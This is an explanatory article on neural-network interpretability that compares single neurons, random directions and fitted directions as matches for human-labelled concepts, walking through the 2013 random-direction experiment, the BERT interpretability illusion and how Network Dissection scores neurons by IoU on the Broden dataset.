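# Network Dissection and Net2Vec: do single neurons or random directions match human concepts?

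## What does it mean for a neuron or a direction to match a concept?

Network Dissection and Net2Vec are two methods for finding out what the inner parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Both start with a trained network and a collection of pictures in which people have marked where concepts appear, such as dogs, roads or the color blue. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) looks for the concept that best fits each individual neuron. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) starts from each concept instead and learns a weighted combination of neurons that picks it out.

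A layer with 256 neurons describes each spot of an image with 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space. The neurons supply one set of axes for that space, but infinitely many other sets would describe the same points just as exactly. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether the neurons' axes are better than other axes at matching the concepts people have words for.

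### Neurons and their activation maps

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier turns that grid into a label through a series of layers. A convolutional layer works as a set of small detectors. Each detector takes a patch of the layer below, say five positions by five, multiplies every value in the patch by a weight learned in training, and adds up the products and a constant. It then applies a function called ReLU, which outputs zero if the total is negative and the total itself otherwise. The detector repeats this calculation with the same weights for patches across the whole image.

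A neuron is one such detector. Its outputs form a grid, called the neuron's activation map, with one value per position. The value is high where the patch fits the weights and low or zero elsewhere. The map is much coarser than the image. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, one of the classifiers that Fong and Vedaldi probed, the map is 14 by 14, so each value corresponds to a sizeable block of the image.

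The literature has no settled word for a detector in a convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues write "unit" and Fong and Vedaldi write "filter", while *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses "neuron" for one detector at one position and "channel" for the whole detector. The same article describes a layer's output as a cube, with positions in the image along two dimensions and detectors along the third. The slice for one detector is called an activation map, and the slice at a single position is a list with one number from each detector. AlexNet, the 2012 classifier used for much of the later evidence, has 256 detectors in its fifth and last convolutional layer, so the list there has 256 entries.

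### What counts as a match

A concept in these experiments is a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene that people name and label in images. Current usage is often broader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and allows for concepts that a network uses but people have no word for. A neuron that tracked one of those perfectly would still score badly in any experiment that relies on human labels. A low score therefore shows that a neuron doesn't match the available labels, but not that it is meaningless.

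A neuron matches "dog" if its activation map is high where the dogs are and low elsewhere. Fong and Vedaldi ask separately whether a neuron captures a concept fully, without help from other neurons, and whether it captures the concept exclusively, without responding to other things as well. A neuron that is active on every dog and every cat captures "dog" fully but not exclusively. Network Dissection and Net2Vec both measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area that two image regions share divided by the total area they cover, and compute it on a labelled image collection named Broden.

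Such a score measures only correspondence. A neuron could overlap closely with dogs yet have little effect on what the network does with them. Barez and colleagues say that a neuron stands for a concept only if changing its activation also shifts the network's output in the way one would expect for that concept.

### Directions

Take the list of values at one image position and read it as the coordinates of a point. The space that holds all such points is activation space, with one axis per neuron, and those axes together make up the neuron basis (some papers write "natural" or "native" basis). A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. To get its value at a position, multiply each neuron's value by that neuron's weight and add the products:

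value = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

where the a's are the neurons' values and the v's are the weights. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses this geometry to put neurons and combinations of neurons on the same footing, as vectors in one space, which makes it possible to ask whether the vectors that happen to be neurons are any easier to interpret than the rest.

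An invented layer with three neurons shows the arithmetic. Neuron 1 responds to fur, neuron 2 to wheels and neuron 3 to snouts. The table gives each neuron's value at four image positions, along with the values of two directions.

| What the position shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Direction with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Direction with weights (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
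| Dog's face | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4.8 | −0.48 |
| Fur rug | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| Car wheel | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.04 |
| Pig's snout | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.92 |

For the dog's face, the direction with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 4 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. With a cut-off at 4, this direction selects only the dog's face out of the four positions. No single neuron does this. Neuron 1 has the same value on the dog and the rug, and neuron 3 has the same value on the dog and the pig. The direction with weights (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) ranks the wheel first, then the pig, the dog and the rug, an order that matches no named concept.

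A direction's weights are the same at every position of the image, so it has an activation map just as a neuron does. Researchers can therefore score a direction in any way they can score a neuron.

### Rotating the axes

A layer with only two neurons can be drawn on a sheet of paper, with neuron 1 as the horizontal axis and neuron 2 as the vertical one. Each image position is a dot. One dot sits at 4 across and 3 up, and another at 0 across and 5 up. If we turn the two axes anticlockwise by about 37 degrees and leave the dots where they are, the first dot's coordinates become 5 and 0, so it now lies on one of the new axes. The second dot's coordinates become 3 and 4. The distance between the two dots is still about 4.5.

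That is a rotation, a change to new perpendicular axes that keeps all distances between points the same. Each new axis is a direction, a weighted combination of the old neurons. In the drawing, the axis on which the first dot landed has weights 0.8 and 0.6. The same algebra applies to 256 neurons, where a random rotation replaces the 256 neuron axes with 256 random, mutually perpendicular directions.

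Rotating a layer's output destroys no information. Bau and colleagues note that if the rotation is reversed before the next layer, the network computes exactly what it did before. Classification accuracy therefore can't be used to tell which axes are meaningful. Neither can any method that uses only distances between points, which includes several standard tools for comparing networks with one another or with brains, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*.

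To tell one set of axes from another, researchers need to compare them with something outside the layer. De Varda and colleagues distinguish two possible comparisons. Axes might be special because they recur in other, separately trained networks, or because they match properties that people can interpret. Neither implies the other, since two networks could share an axis that nobody can interpret. Network Dissection and Net2Vec are about the match with human concepts.

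### Neurons, random directions and fitted directions

Training sets a neuron's incoming weights, and the researcher uses the neuron's axis unchanged. A random direction's weights are drawn by chance, without reference to any concept. A fitted direction gets its weights from labelled examples. To fit a direction to dogs, a researcher takes images in which the dogs are marked, starts from arbitrary weights, and adjusts them until the weighted sum is high on the dogs and low elsewhere. In the table above, (0.6, 0, 0.8) is the sort of direction that fitting to "dog's face" would produce, and (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) could have come from a random draw.

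People often speak of "directions" without saying whether they mean random directions or ones fitted to a concept, which causes confusion. Comparing neurons with random directions tests whether the neurons are special axes, while comparing them with fitted directions tests whether one neuron is enough to capture a concept. Fitted directions also have a built-in advantage, because every single neuron is itself one of the directions that fitting could select. On the examples used for fitting, and by the same measure, the best possible direction therefore cannot do worse than the best neuron. It can do worse on new examples, particularly if there were few examples to fit. Fitted directions can therefore beat neurons even when neurons match concepts better than random directions do.

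A neuron's axis is not chosen with a concept such as "dog" in mind, but its label also comes from a search. A researcher scores the neuron against a long list of concepts and keeps the best match. With hundreds of neurons and more than a thousand concepts, some fairly high scores may occur by chance. A fair comparison therefore tests the same number of random directions against the same list of concepts, with the same rule for counting a match.

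### Three positions

One view, which Bau and colleagues state as a hypothesis, is that training finds a basis in which different neurons represent different properties of the image, so few other directions in the space have a clear meaning. Anyone who inspects neurons one by one assumes some version of this, usually without arguing for it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, drew attention to that unargued assumption and rejected it. They held that any direction is as meaningful as a neuron, because meaning lies in the space as a whole. If a layer places related images near one another, the images farthest along almost any direction may well be related, and the neuron axes are some of those directions. They compared this to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. The relations between words survive a rotation of the axes, so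 single coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

The remaining view is that concepts lie along particular directions that are neither neurons nor random. Fong and Vedaldi argue for it on the grounds that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than the number of concepts a network may need to make sense of a complicated scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, has 256 neurons, while Broden has 1,197 labelled concepts. If the network represents them all, it cannot give each its own neuron. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the network does represent them all, and it leaves open whether any given concept, such as "dog", has its own neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also treat directions as the basic unit, but add that single neurons are often the most helpful directions to study.

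A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites such neurons as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to single neurons. A common explanation for them is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

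As De Varda and colleagues show, a neuron may code for several things at once and still favour some of them more strongly than a random mixture of all the neurons would. The existence of polysemantic neurons therefore does not imply that neuron axes are arbitrary.

Two of the three views can be tested by counting the concepts that a layer's neurons match, rotating the axes at random, and counting again. If any direction is as good as a neuron, the matched concepts will change but their number should stay roughly the same. If neurons are special axes, the number should fall. The third view, that concepts have particular directions of their own, does not by itself predict the count. It can be tested by fitting a weighted combination of neurons to each concept, then checking whether the combination matches the concept better than the best single neuron does and how many neurons the weights are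 spread over.

Milder versions of these views can be true together. For example, neurons might match concepts better than random directions but worse than fitted ones. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that features can line up with neurons but need not, even where the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats their axes differently from other directions.

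### Why the answer matters

If neurons are arbitrary axes, a researcher learns no more from labelling them one by one than from labelling random directions. One person could label one neuron in a layer "dog" and another "road". A colleague who first rotated the axes could write an equally convincing list with different entries, and neither list would better describe how the network divides up its inputs. Experiments that switch off one neuron to find out what the network loses would have the same problem, because there would be no reason to choose that neuron over a mixture of neurons.

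If the neuron axes carry meaning, lists matching neurons to concepts are informative and short. Bereska and Gavves observe that in the ideal case of one concept per neuron, understanding a network would mean characterising its neurons and their connections. Polysemantic neurons make this much harder. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, a single connection in the network becomes 25 to disentangle. If the axes do carry meaning, methods that treat all rotations of the space as equivalent would also miss real structure.

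Directions have their own practical drawback because a layer has infinitely many of them. A researcher can examine a layer's finite set of neurons one by one without deciding beforehand what to look for, but fitting a direction to labelled examples requires someone to choose and label the concept first.

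## Why did researchers think random directions were as meaningful as neurons?

By 2013 researchers had a simple way to work out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. They ran a large set of images through the network and looked at the ones that activated the neuron most. If those were all dogs, they called it a dog neuron. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random directions and got sets of images that looked just as coherent, so they concluded that neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

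### Reading a neuron from its top images

In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) used single neurons as if they were object detectors. They computed a neuron's activation on about 10 million image regions held out from training, dropped near-duplicates, and displayed the regions that activated it most. Some neurons responded to people or text, others to arrays of dots or shiny reflections.

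The most careful use of the routine came a year after Szegedy and colleagues challenged it. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the AlexNet design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 object categories, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as offices and streets. The second network's training labels named only the scene, not the objects in it.

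For each neuron, Zhou and colleagues picked the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. To find which region of each image mattered, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a different small patch covered, and recorded how much the activation changed. Paid online workers then looked at the neuron's top 60 images, showing only the relevant region. The workers named a common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and classed the theme as a colour, texture, surface, object part, object or scene. They also had to spot three planted images that didn't belong.

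A neuron's "precision" was the share of images that fitted the theme. Around 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%. Of the 256 neurons in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people, six detected lamps and 115 detected no object. Each of the six lamp detectors responded most strongly to a different type of lamp.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why neurons detected some objects more than others. They counted how many neurons detected each kind of object and compared the counts with how often that object was the best clue to the type of scene. The correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.54 between the counts and how common each object was in the pictures. So the workers' labels seem to reflect what the network had learned, but it's less clear that they reflect something about neurons. If the whole layer separates beds from lamps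 because that helps to tell scenes apart, the top images along random directions might show the same objects. Zhou and colleagues didn't test random directions, so there is nothing to compare their 60% with.

### The 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the usual routine as a formula. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that a layer gives for an image x, and let I be a set of images that the network did not see in training. To inspect neuron i, a researcher looks for

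x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I

The symbol eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. The angle brackets mean the weighted sum that gives a direction's value, which for eᵢ is just neuron i's activation. "Arg max" picks the image for which that value is largest. In practice, researchers take several images at or near the maximum and display them in a row.

The experiment changes one symbol:

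x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all x in I

Here v is a random direction, so every neuron in the layer may contribute to the value. If neurons are more meaningful than random directions, the rows for v should look more jumbled than the rows for eᵢ.

The first test used a network that reads handwritten digits, with the standard test images as I. The paper shows rows for four neurons and four random directions. It describes one neuron as sensitive to a round stroke in the lower part of the digit, and another to a diagonal straight stroke. It describes one random direction as "lower left loop" and links another to a round stroke at the upper right. From the descriptions alone, a reader could not tell which set came from neurons.

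Szegedy and colleagues then repeated the test on AlexNet, using photographs from its validation set. They report that the rows appear meaningful for both neurons and random directions, and that the images within a row share many properties.

They concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents. They thought this cast doubt on the idea that networks "disentangle" their inputs by putting different properties of an image on different neurons. They wrote in the abstract that there is no distinction between neurons and random combinations, but in the introduction they wrote only that the whole space, rather than individual neurons, *seems* to contain the bulk of the meaning.

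They were partly criticising their own earlier work. Three of the four publications they cite as examples of the routine were co-written by Dumitru Erhan, Ian Goodfellow or Rob Fergus, who also co-wrote the 2013 paper. One of the three, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), had refined the routine by projecting a neuron's activity back onto the pixels to show which structures in an image patch had activated it.

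### The comparison with word vectors

The claim also had support from outside vision. Szegedy and colleagues cited *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), which trained simple networks to produce word vectors. Arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies. For example, if you subtract the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and add the vector for "small", the closest word to the result, measured by angle, should be "smallest". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such questions and counted an answer as correct only if the closest word exactly matched the expected one.

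Rotating the axes cannot change a score on this test. For a rotation R and word vectors a, b and c,

R(a − b + c) = Ra − Rb + Rc

so the answer to the sum rotates along with the words. A rotation also preserves angles, so the closest word stays the same. When Mikolov and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the same data, the best of the four on questions about meaning got 55% of them right. It would get the same 55% in any rotated set of axes. From this stability Szegedy and colleagues inferred that single coordinates of word vectors are unlikely to carry meaning.

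This inference is weaker than it looks. Like classification accuracy, a score that rotation can't change can't show which axes are meaningful, so it isn't evidence that all of them are equally meaningful. For example, a word-vector model might have one coordinate that tracked gender perfectly, and its analogy score would still stay the same after any rotation.

Word-vector models also differ from image networks in how they treat individual coordinates. To save computing time, Mikolov and colleagues had removed the non-linear hidden layer that earlier language networks used. Their models therefore have no step like AlexNet's ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the totals before applying ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it, so the neuron axes have a role in AlexNet's computation that no coordinate has in the word-vector models. Evidence from word vectors therefore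 can't settle whether AlexNet's neuron axes carry meaning, though this difference doesn't prove that they do.

### How strong was the evidence?

The main evidence was rows of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. They did not score the rows or count how many directions passed or failed, and they used no raters who were unaware of which rows came from neurons. They also did not explain how they drew the random weights or chose which rows to print. The rest of the paper is about adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people barely notice but the network gets them wrong. In that part, the researchers did state that they picked the AlexNet examples at random, with no selection afterwards.

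Even if the four directions had been picked at random, they would have been weak evidence of how often random directions have coherent top images. If only 47% of random directions did, four picked at random would all look coherent about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four coherent directions out of four are therefore compatible with a true rate of about half, and the rate for neurons could be well above that.

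The descriptions were also flexible. One of the digit neurons is described as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and the caption for one of the random directions has a similar "or". A description that joins two properties with "or" fits a great many rows. A single broad label can also fit many different images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found an AlexNet neuron whose top 15 images included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggest that it may be a "something underwater" neuron or may mix several different things. They tried two further methods and still couldn't tell which.

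The top images also show only a tiny part of what a neuron does. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis covers a particular subset of inputs and does not explain behaviour on the rest. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) show how much the top images can miss. They recorded AlexNet's activations on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. Like Zhou and colleagues, they took the 60 photographs that activated each neuron most, but they used the photographs' category labels instead of human raters.

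Monarch butterflies appeared in 59 of the 60 images that most activated one neuron in a later layer, where each neuron outputs a single number for the whole image. By Zhou's criterion, this neuron is an excellent butterfly detector. But the collection held 1,241 images of monarch butterflies, so 95% of them fell outside the top 60, and 72 didn't activate the neuron at all. Lowering the cut-off enough to include most of the butterflies also included so many other images that over 99% of those selected showed something else.

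Monarchs made up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs, so 59 monarchs in the neuron's top 60 images is far more than chance would produce. Gale and colleagues think the neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. Its top images are evidence about the neuron, but they make it seem to match the concept much more closely than it does. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi had already made a related objection to judging neurons by their top images alone.

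A random direction can have coherent top images, and this is the part of the 2013 claim that still holds. The invented layer of fur, wheel and snout neurons helps explain why. The direction with weights (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) matched no concept, yet the car wheel had the highest value on it. With thousands of photographs instead of four, similar car wheels might take many of the top places, and the top images would then look coherent. *Feature Visualization* reports, from experience with another image classifier, that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than neurons do. It gives no figures, and its examples were hand-picked.

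If the top images along a random direction can be coherent, then finding coherent top images for a neuron doesn't show that the neuron is special. But it doesn't follow that neurons and random directions are equally meaningful. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared the two by counting concept matches and found more for neurons.

### The same test with blind raters, in a language model

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a close equivalent of the 2013 image test on text, using blind annotators. Nobody seems to have rerun the image test itself that way. BERT is a 2018 language model whose last layer represents a sentence with 768 numbers. They passed 624,712 sentences through it from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They took the ten sentences with the highest values for a neuron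 or a random direction, and drew other sets of ten at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was a top ten or a random draw.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
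| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong. When annotators found one, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. This is much better evidence than the 2013 rows, because it has a count, a baseline and annotators who didn't know what they were looking at. But with only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the study could have missed a true gap of up to roughly 20 percentage points either way.

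Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the patterns changed with the collection of text, so they did not conclude that every direction in BERT is meaningful. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they were historical statements that began with a date, and in the novels they described characters taking things out of coats and briefcases. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Someone who used only one collection would have labeled the neuron confidently but wrongly, and the same was true of random directions. This mistake is the "interpretability illusion" in the paper's title.

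They trace it to three causes. Each collection covers a different narrow region of BERT's activation space, so each has a different kind of sentence at the extreme of a given direction. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Annotators also differ in how many patterns they see, from about 0.6 per direction for the least generous to 1.6 for the most generous.

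Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora set, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons. But removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%, of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for directions that keep the same meaning across all four collections. They sorted each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs in single collections, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four, compared with almost none expected by chance. So some neurons track certain words, mostly common ones such as "can" and "is", across very different kinds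 of text. This check uses the whole range of a neuron's activations, not just the top ten. But they ran it only on neurons, so we can't tell whether random directions would have done as well.

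## How does Network Dissection score a neuron against a concept?

In the 2013 comparison, people looked at a few pictures per neuron and judged whether they had something in common. Network Dissection replaces that judgement with a measurement. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues mark the parts of the images where it is most active and compare them with the parts that people have labelled with concepts such as "dog" or "road". The neuron gets the label that overlaps best with its marked areas, if the overlap is large enough. Counting the different labels in a layer gives a single number for a whole set of axes.

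### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden (the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset") to get labels for concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | Marked pixels |
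| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | Marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | Marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | Software | 59,250 | Marked pixels |

The second column adds up to 1,376 concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) list the same counts but give the total as 1,197 without explaining the difference.

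Scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture, so every pixel in a picture labelled "street" counts as street. Labels for objects, parts and materials apply only to the pixels that show them. Software labelled the colours by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names, based on earlier research into how people name colours.

The five collections used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms until each concept corresponded to an English word. They ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". They also left out concepts with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

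A neuron can only get a label from this list. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something a neuron might detect but that has no label in Broden. A neuron that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may have "chair" as its closest label, but it will overlap with only a small part of each chair.

### From an activation map to a label

The procedure for one neuron, which the paper calls neuron k, has six steps:

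1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record the neuron's activation map for each one. The network's weights stay as they are.
2. Pool the neuron's values from all positions in all images, and find the cut-off T_k that only the top 0.5% exceed. In symbols, P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005, where a_k is the neuron's value at a position.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation.
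4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map is at or above T_k. The marked pixels in image x are the neuron's mask, M_k(x).
5. For each concept c, compare the mask with L_c(x), the pixels that have that label, and compute the IoU.
6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU. If its IoU is above 0.04, call the neuron a detector for that concept. Otherwise, the neuron gets no label.

The formula in step 5 is

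IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars mean "number of pixels in", so the numerator is the shared area and the denominator is the total area. Each sum runs over many images before the division, which gives one score for the whole collection rather than an average of per-image scores. A dog that fills the picture therefore affects the score more than a dog in the distance. Mask pixels in pictures without dogs lower the score because they add only to the denominator.

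For a concept such as "dog", the sums include only images with at least one object label. The texture collection has no object labels, so without this rule, a good dog neuron would lower its score by detecting a dog in a texture image. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released follows the same rule and assigns each label to the one category in which it has the greatest coverage.

Each neuron has its own cut-off, so neurons with large values get no advantage over neurons with small ones. Every neuron also gets a mask, whether or not it responds to anything recognisable. The mask covers 0.5% of positions, which is about one position per image on average in VGG-16's last activation map, where each image has 196. If a neuron responded only to dogs, its mask would cover parts of the dog pictures and be empty for most of the others.

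Enlarging the map introduces a small error. Bau and colleagues place each value at the centre of the image patch it depends on, so if the neuron responds to something near the edge of the patch, the mask will be off by a few pixels, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

Zhou and colleagues chose the 0.5% cut-off because it favours specific concepts over general ones. They tried cut-offs from 0.25% to 4%. With a stricter cut-off than 0.5%, they found fewer objects. With a looser one, more neurons got general labels such as colours and textures. For example, one neuron responds to paintings and another to horses, but at loose cut-offs the best label for both was "brown". The two neurons got different labels only at the strict cut-off.

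### What an IoU of 0.04 means

An overlap of 4% can be substantial when a neuron's mask is small. Suppose the images with object labels contain a million pixels in total, and dogs cover 50,000 of them, or 5%. A neuron's mask covers 5,000 pixels, or 0.5%, and 3,000 of those are on dogs. The mask and the dogs together cover 5,000 + 50,000 − 3,000 = 52,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000 / 52,000, or about 0.058. This is above the 4% threshold, so the neuron counts as a dog detector. The table shows the results for other overlaps.

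| Mask pixels on dogs | Share of the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (expected by chance) | 5% | 0.0046 |
| 2,116 | 42% | 0.040 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 0.058 |
| 5,000 (the whole mask) | 100% | 0.10 |

Even a perfect mask, whose pixels all fall on dogs, scores only 0.10 because it is too small to cover all the dogs. A randomly placed mask scores about 0.0046, so the 0.04 threshold is roughly nine times chance. The threshold is still loose, because a neuron can pass as a dog detector when 58% of its mask falls on other things and the mask misses 96% of the dog pixels. A "detector" here is a neuron strongly associated with a concept, but its mask may not outline the concept accurately.

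The chance figure also assumes one concept chosen in advance, whereas Network Dissection keeps the best-scoring of 1,197 concepts. Random directions put through the same search are therefore a fairer baseline, and Bau and colleagues used them in their rotation test.

Because the mask has a fixed size, a neuron can't match concepts that cover too many pixels. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, a mask of 0.5% cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 even if it lies entirely inside the concept (0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04). This limit affects colours most. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of pixels and has a maximum IoU of about 0.055. A colour much more common than that can't be matched at all. This may be why the painting and horse neurons matched "brown" only at looser cut-offs.

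For very rare concepts, the mask is instead too large. If a concept covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, the mask is more than 25 times its size, so the IoU stays below 0.04 even if the mask includes every pixel of the concept.

These limits are exact only if the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels in the images used for the score. Bau and colleagues set the 0.5% over all of Broden but compute each IoU only on the images labelled for one category, so the share can differ. A neuron that responds to textures might mark 2% of the pixels in the texture images and much less elsewhere. Its highest possible IoU with a texture that covers 12.5% of those pixels would be 0.16, well above the IoU threshold. For colours, the mask's share stays close to 0.5% because every image in Broden has colour labels.

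The best neurons score far above 0.04, but even they are a long way from outlining their concepts exactly. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show neurons from three networks trained to recognise places. In ResNet-152, one neuron matches "train" with an IoU of 0.293, another matches "dog" with 0.216 and a third "house" with 0.142. VGG-16 has a dog neuron at 0.205, but the better of its two house neurons reaches only 0.070. If the neuron's mask and the trains covered equal areas, an IoU of 0.293 would mean that about 45% of each overlapped the other.

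Bau and colleagues don't derive the 0.04 threshold. They say that other thresholds change the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. The threshold therefore matters less for comparing two layers than for stating how many detectors a layer has.

### Counting unique detectors

Bau and colleagues score a layer by counting the different concepts its neurons match, which they call the number of unique detectors. If four neurons match "dog", one matches "road" and the rest match nothing, the layer has five detectors but only two unique ones.

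Zhou and colleagues prefer this number because it reflects the range of concepts a layer covers. A layer whose hundred detectors all matched grass would score one. They also note that a layer with more neurons has more chances to match a new concept, so the count may favour large networks. Comparing a layer with a rotated version of itself avoids this problem because both have the same number of axes.

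In the paper, each neuron contributes only its top label, but one of the plotting scripts that Bau and colleagues released keeps the best label in each of the six categories. Under the script's rule, a neuron that passes the threshold for both "grass" and "green" adds one concept under objects and another under colours. Both rules are reasonable, but they give different totals, so someone repeating the experiment should check which one they are using before comparing their numbers with the published charts.

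### Do people agree with the labels?

A high IoU doesn't guarantee that the label describes the neuron well. Bau and colleagues checked this by paying online raters to judge neurons from all five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) of an AlexNet. The network was trained on Places205, the scene photographs from the 2014 study of scene networks.

The check started with descriptions from that earlier study, in which three people had described each neuron in a short phrase. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if all three differed, the one from the most confident person. They then asked raters whether the phrase was valid, and counted the neuron as interpretable only if the raters said yes.

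For each interpretable neuron, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a word or short phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection, and the raters didn't know which were which.

| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
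|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are clearly worse than the human ones in every layer, but are best in conv5, the layer that Bau and colleagues later rotated. The 71% applies only to the 194 neurons that people could describe, so it amounts to about 138 neurons, or just over half of the layer.

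In Zhou and colleagues' results for conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object neurons and 86% for scene neurons. They accepted slightly fewer of the human labels for scene neurons, 81%, though there were only 21 such neurons. The automatic labels did poorly on textures, where raters accepted 39% of them, compared with 96% of the human labels. A drop in the number of texture detectors is therefore harder to interpret than a drop in the number of object detectors.

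Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden, which has too few simple colours and textures to describe what the neurons there respond to. Some mismatches also come from wording. One neuron in conv4 was labelled "crosswalk" by the automatic method and "horizontal lines" by people. Another was labelled "chequered" by the method and "windows" by people. Both labels could plausibly fit the patches, and the experiment doesn't show which is closer to what the neuron computes.

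The raters saw only the images that activated each neuron most, so the check, like the older method of reading neurons from their top images, can't show how a neuron responds to other images. The IoU partly makes up for this, since every labelled dog that the mask misses lowers the score. The check also had no control labels, such as randomly chosen ones, so we don't know how often raters would accept a wrong label.

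### Layers, network designs and training data

Bau and colleagues used the count to compare the layers of two AlexNets, one trained on Places205 and the other on ImageNet, which is sorted by object category. In both, colours and textures were the most common matches in the first two layers, and more objects and parts appeared in conv5. The human descriptions of neurons in the Places205 network show the same shift. People named a colour for 36 of the 57 interpretable neurons in conv1 and an object for two. In conv5, they named an object for 114 of 194 and a colour for 12.

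They then compared the last convolutional layers of several network designs. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which made the order from most to fewest unique detectors ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. All five are convolutional designs published between 2012 (AlexNet) and 2017 (DenseNet), so we can't use this ranking to predict how more recent image models would compare.

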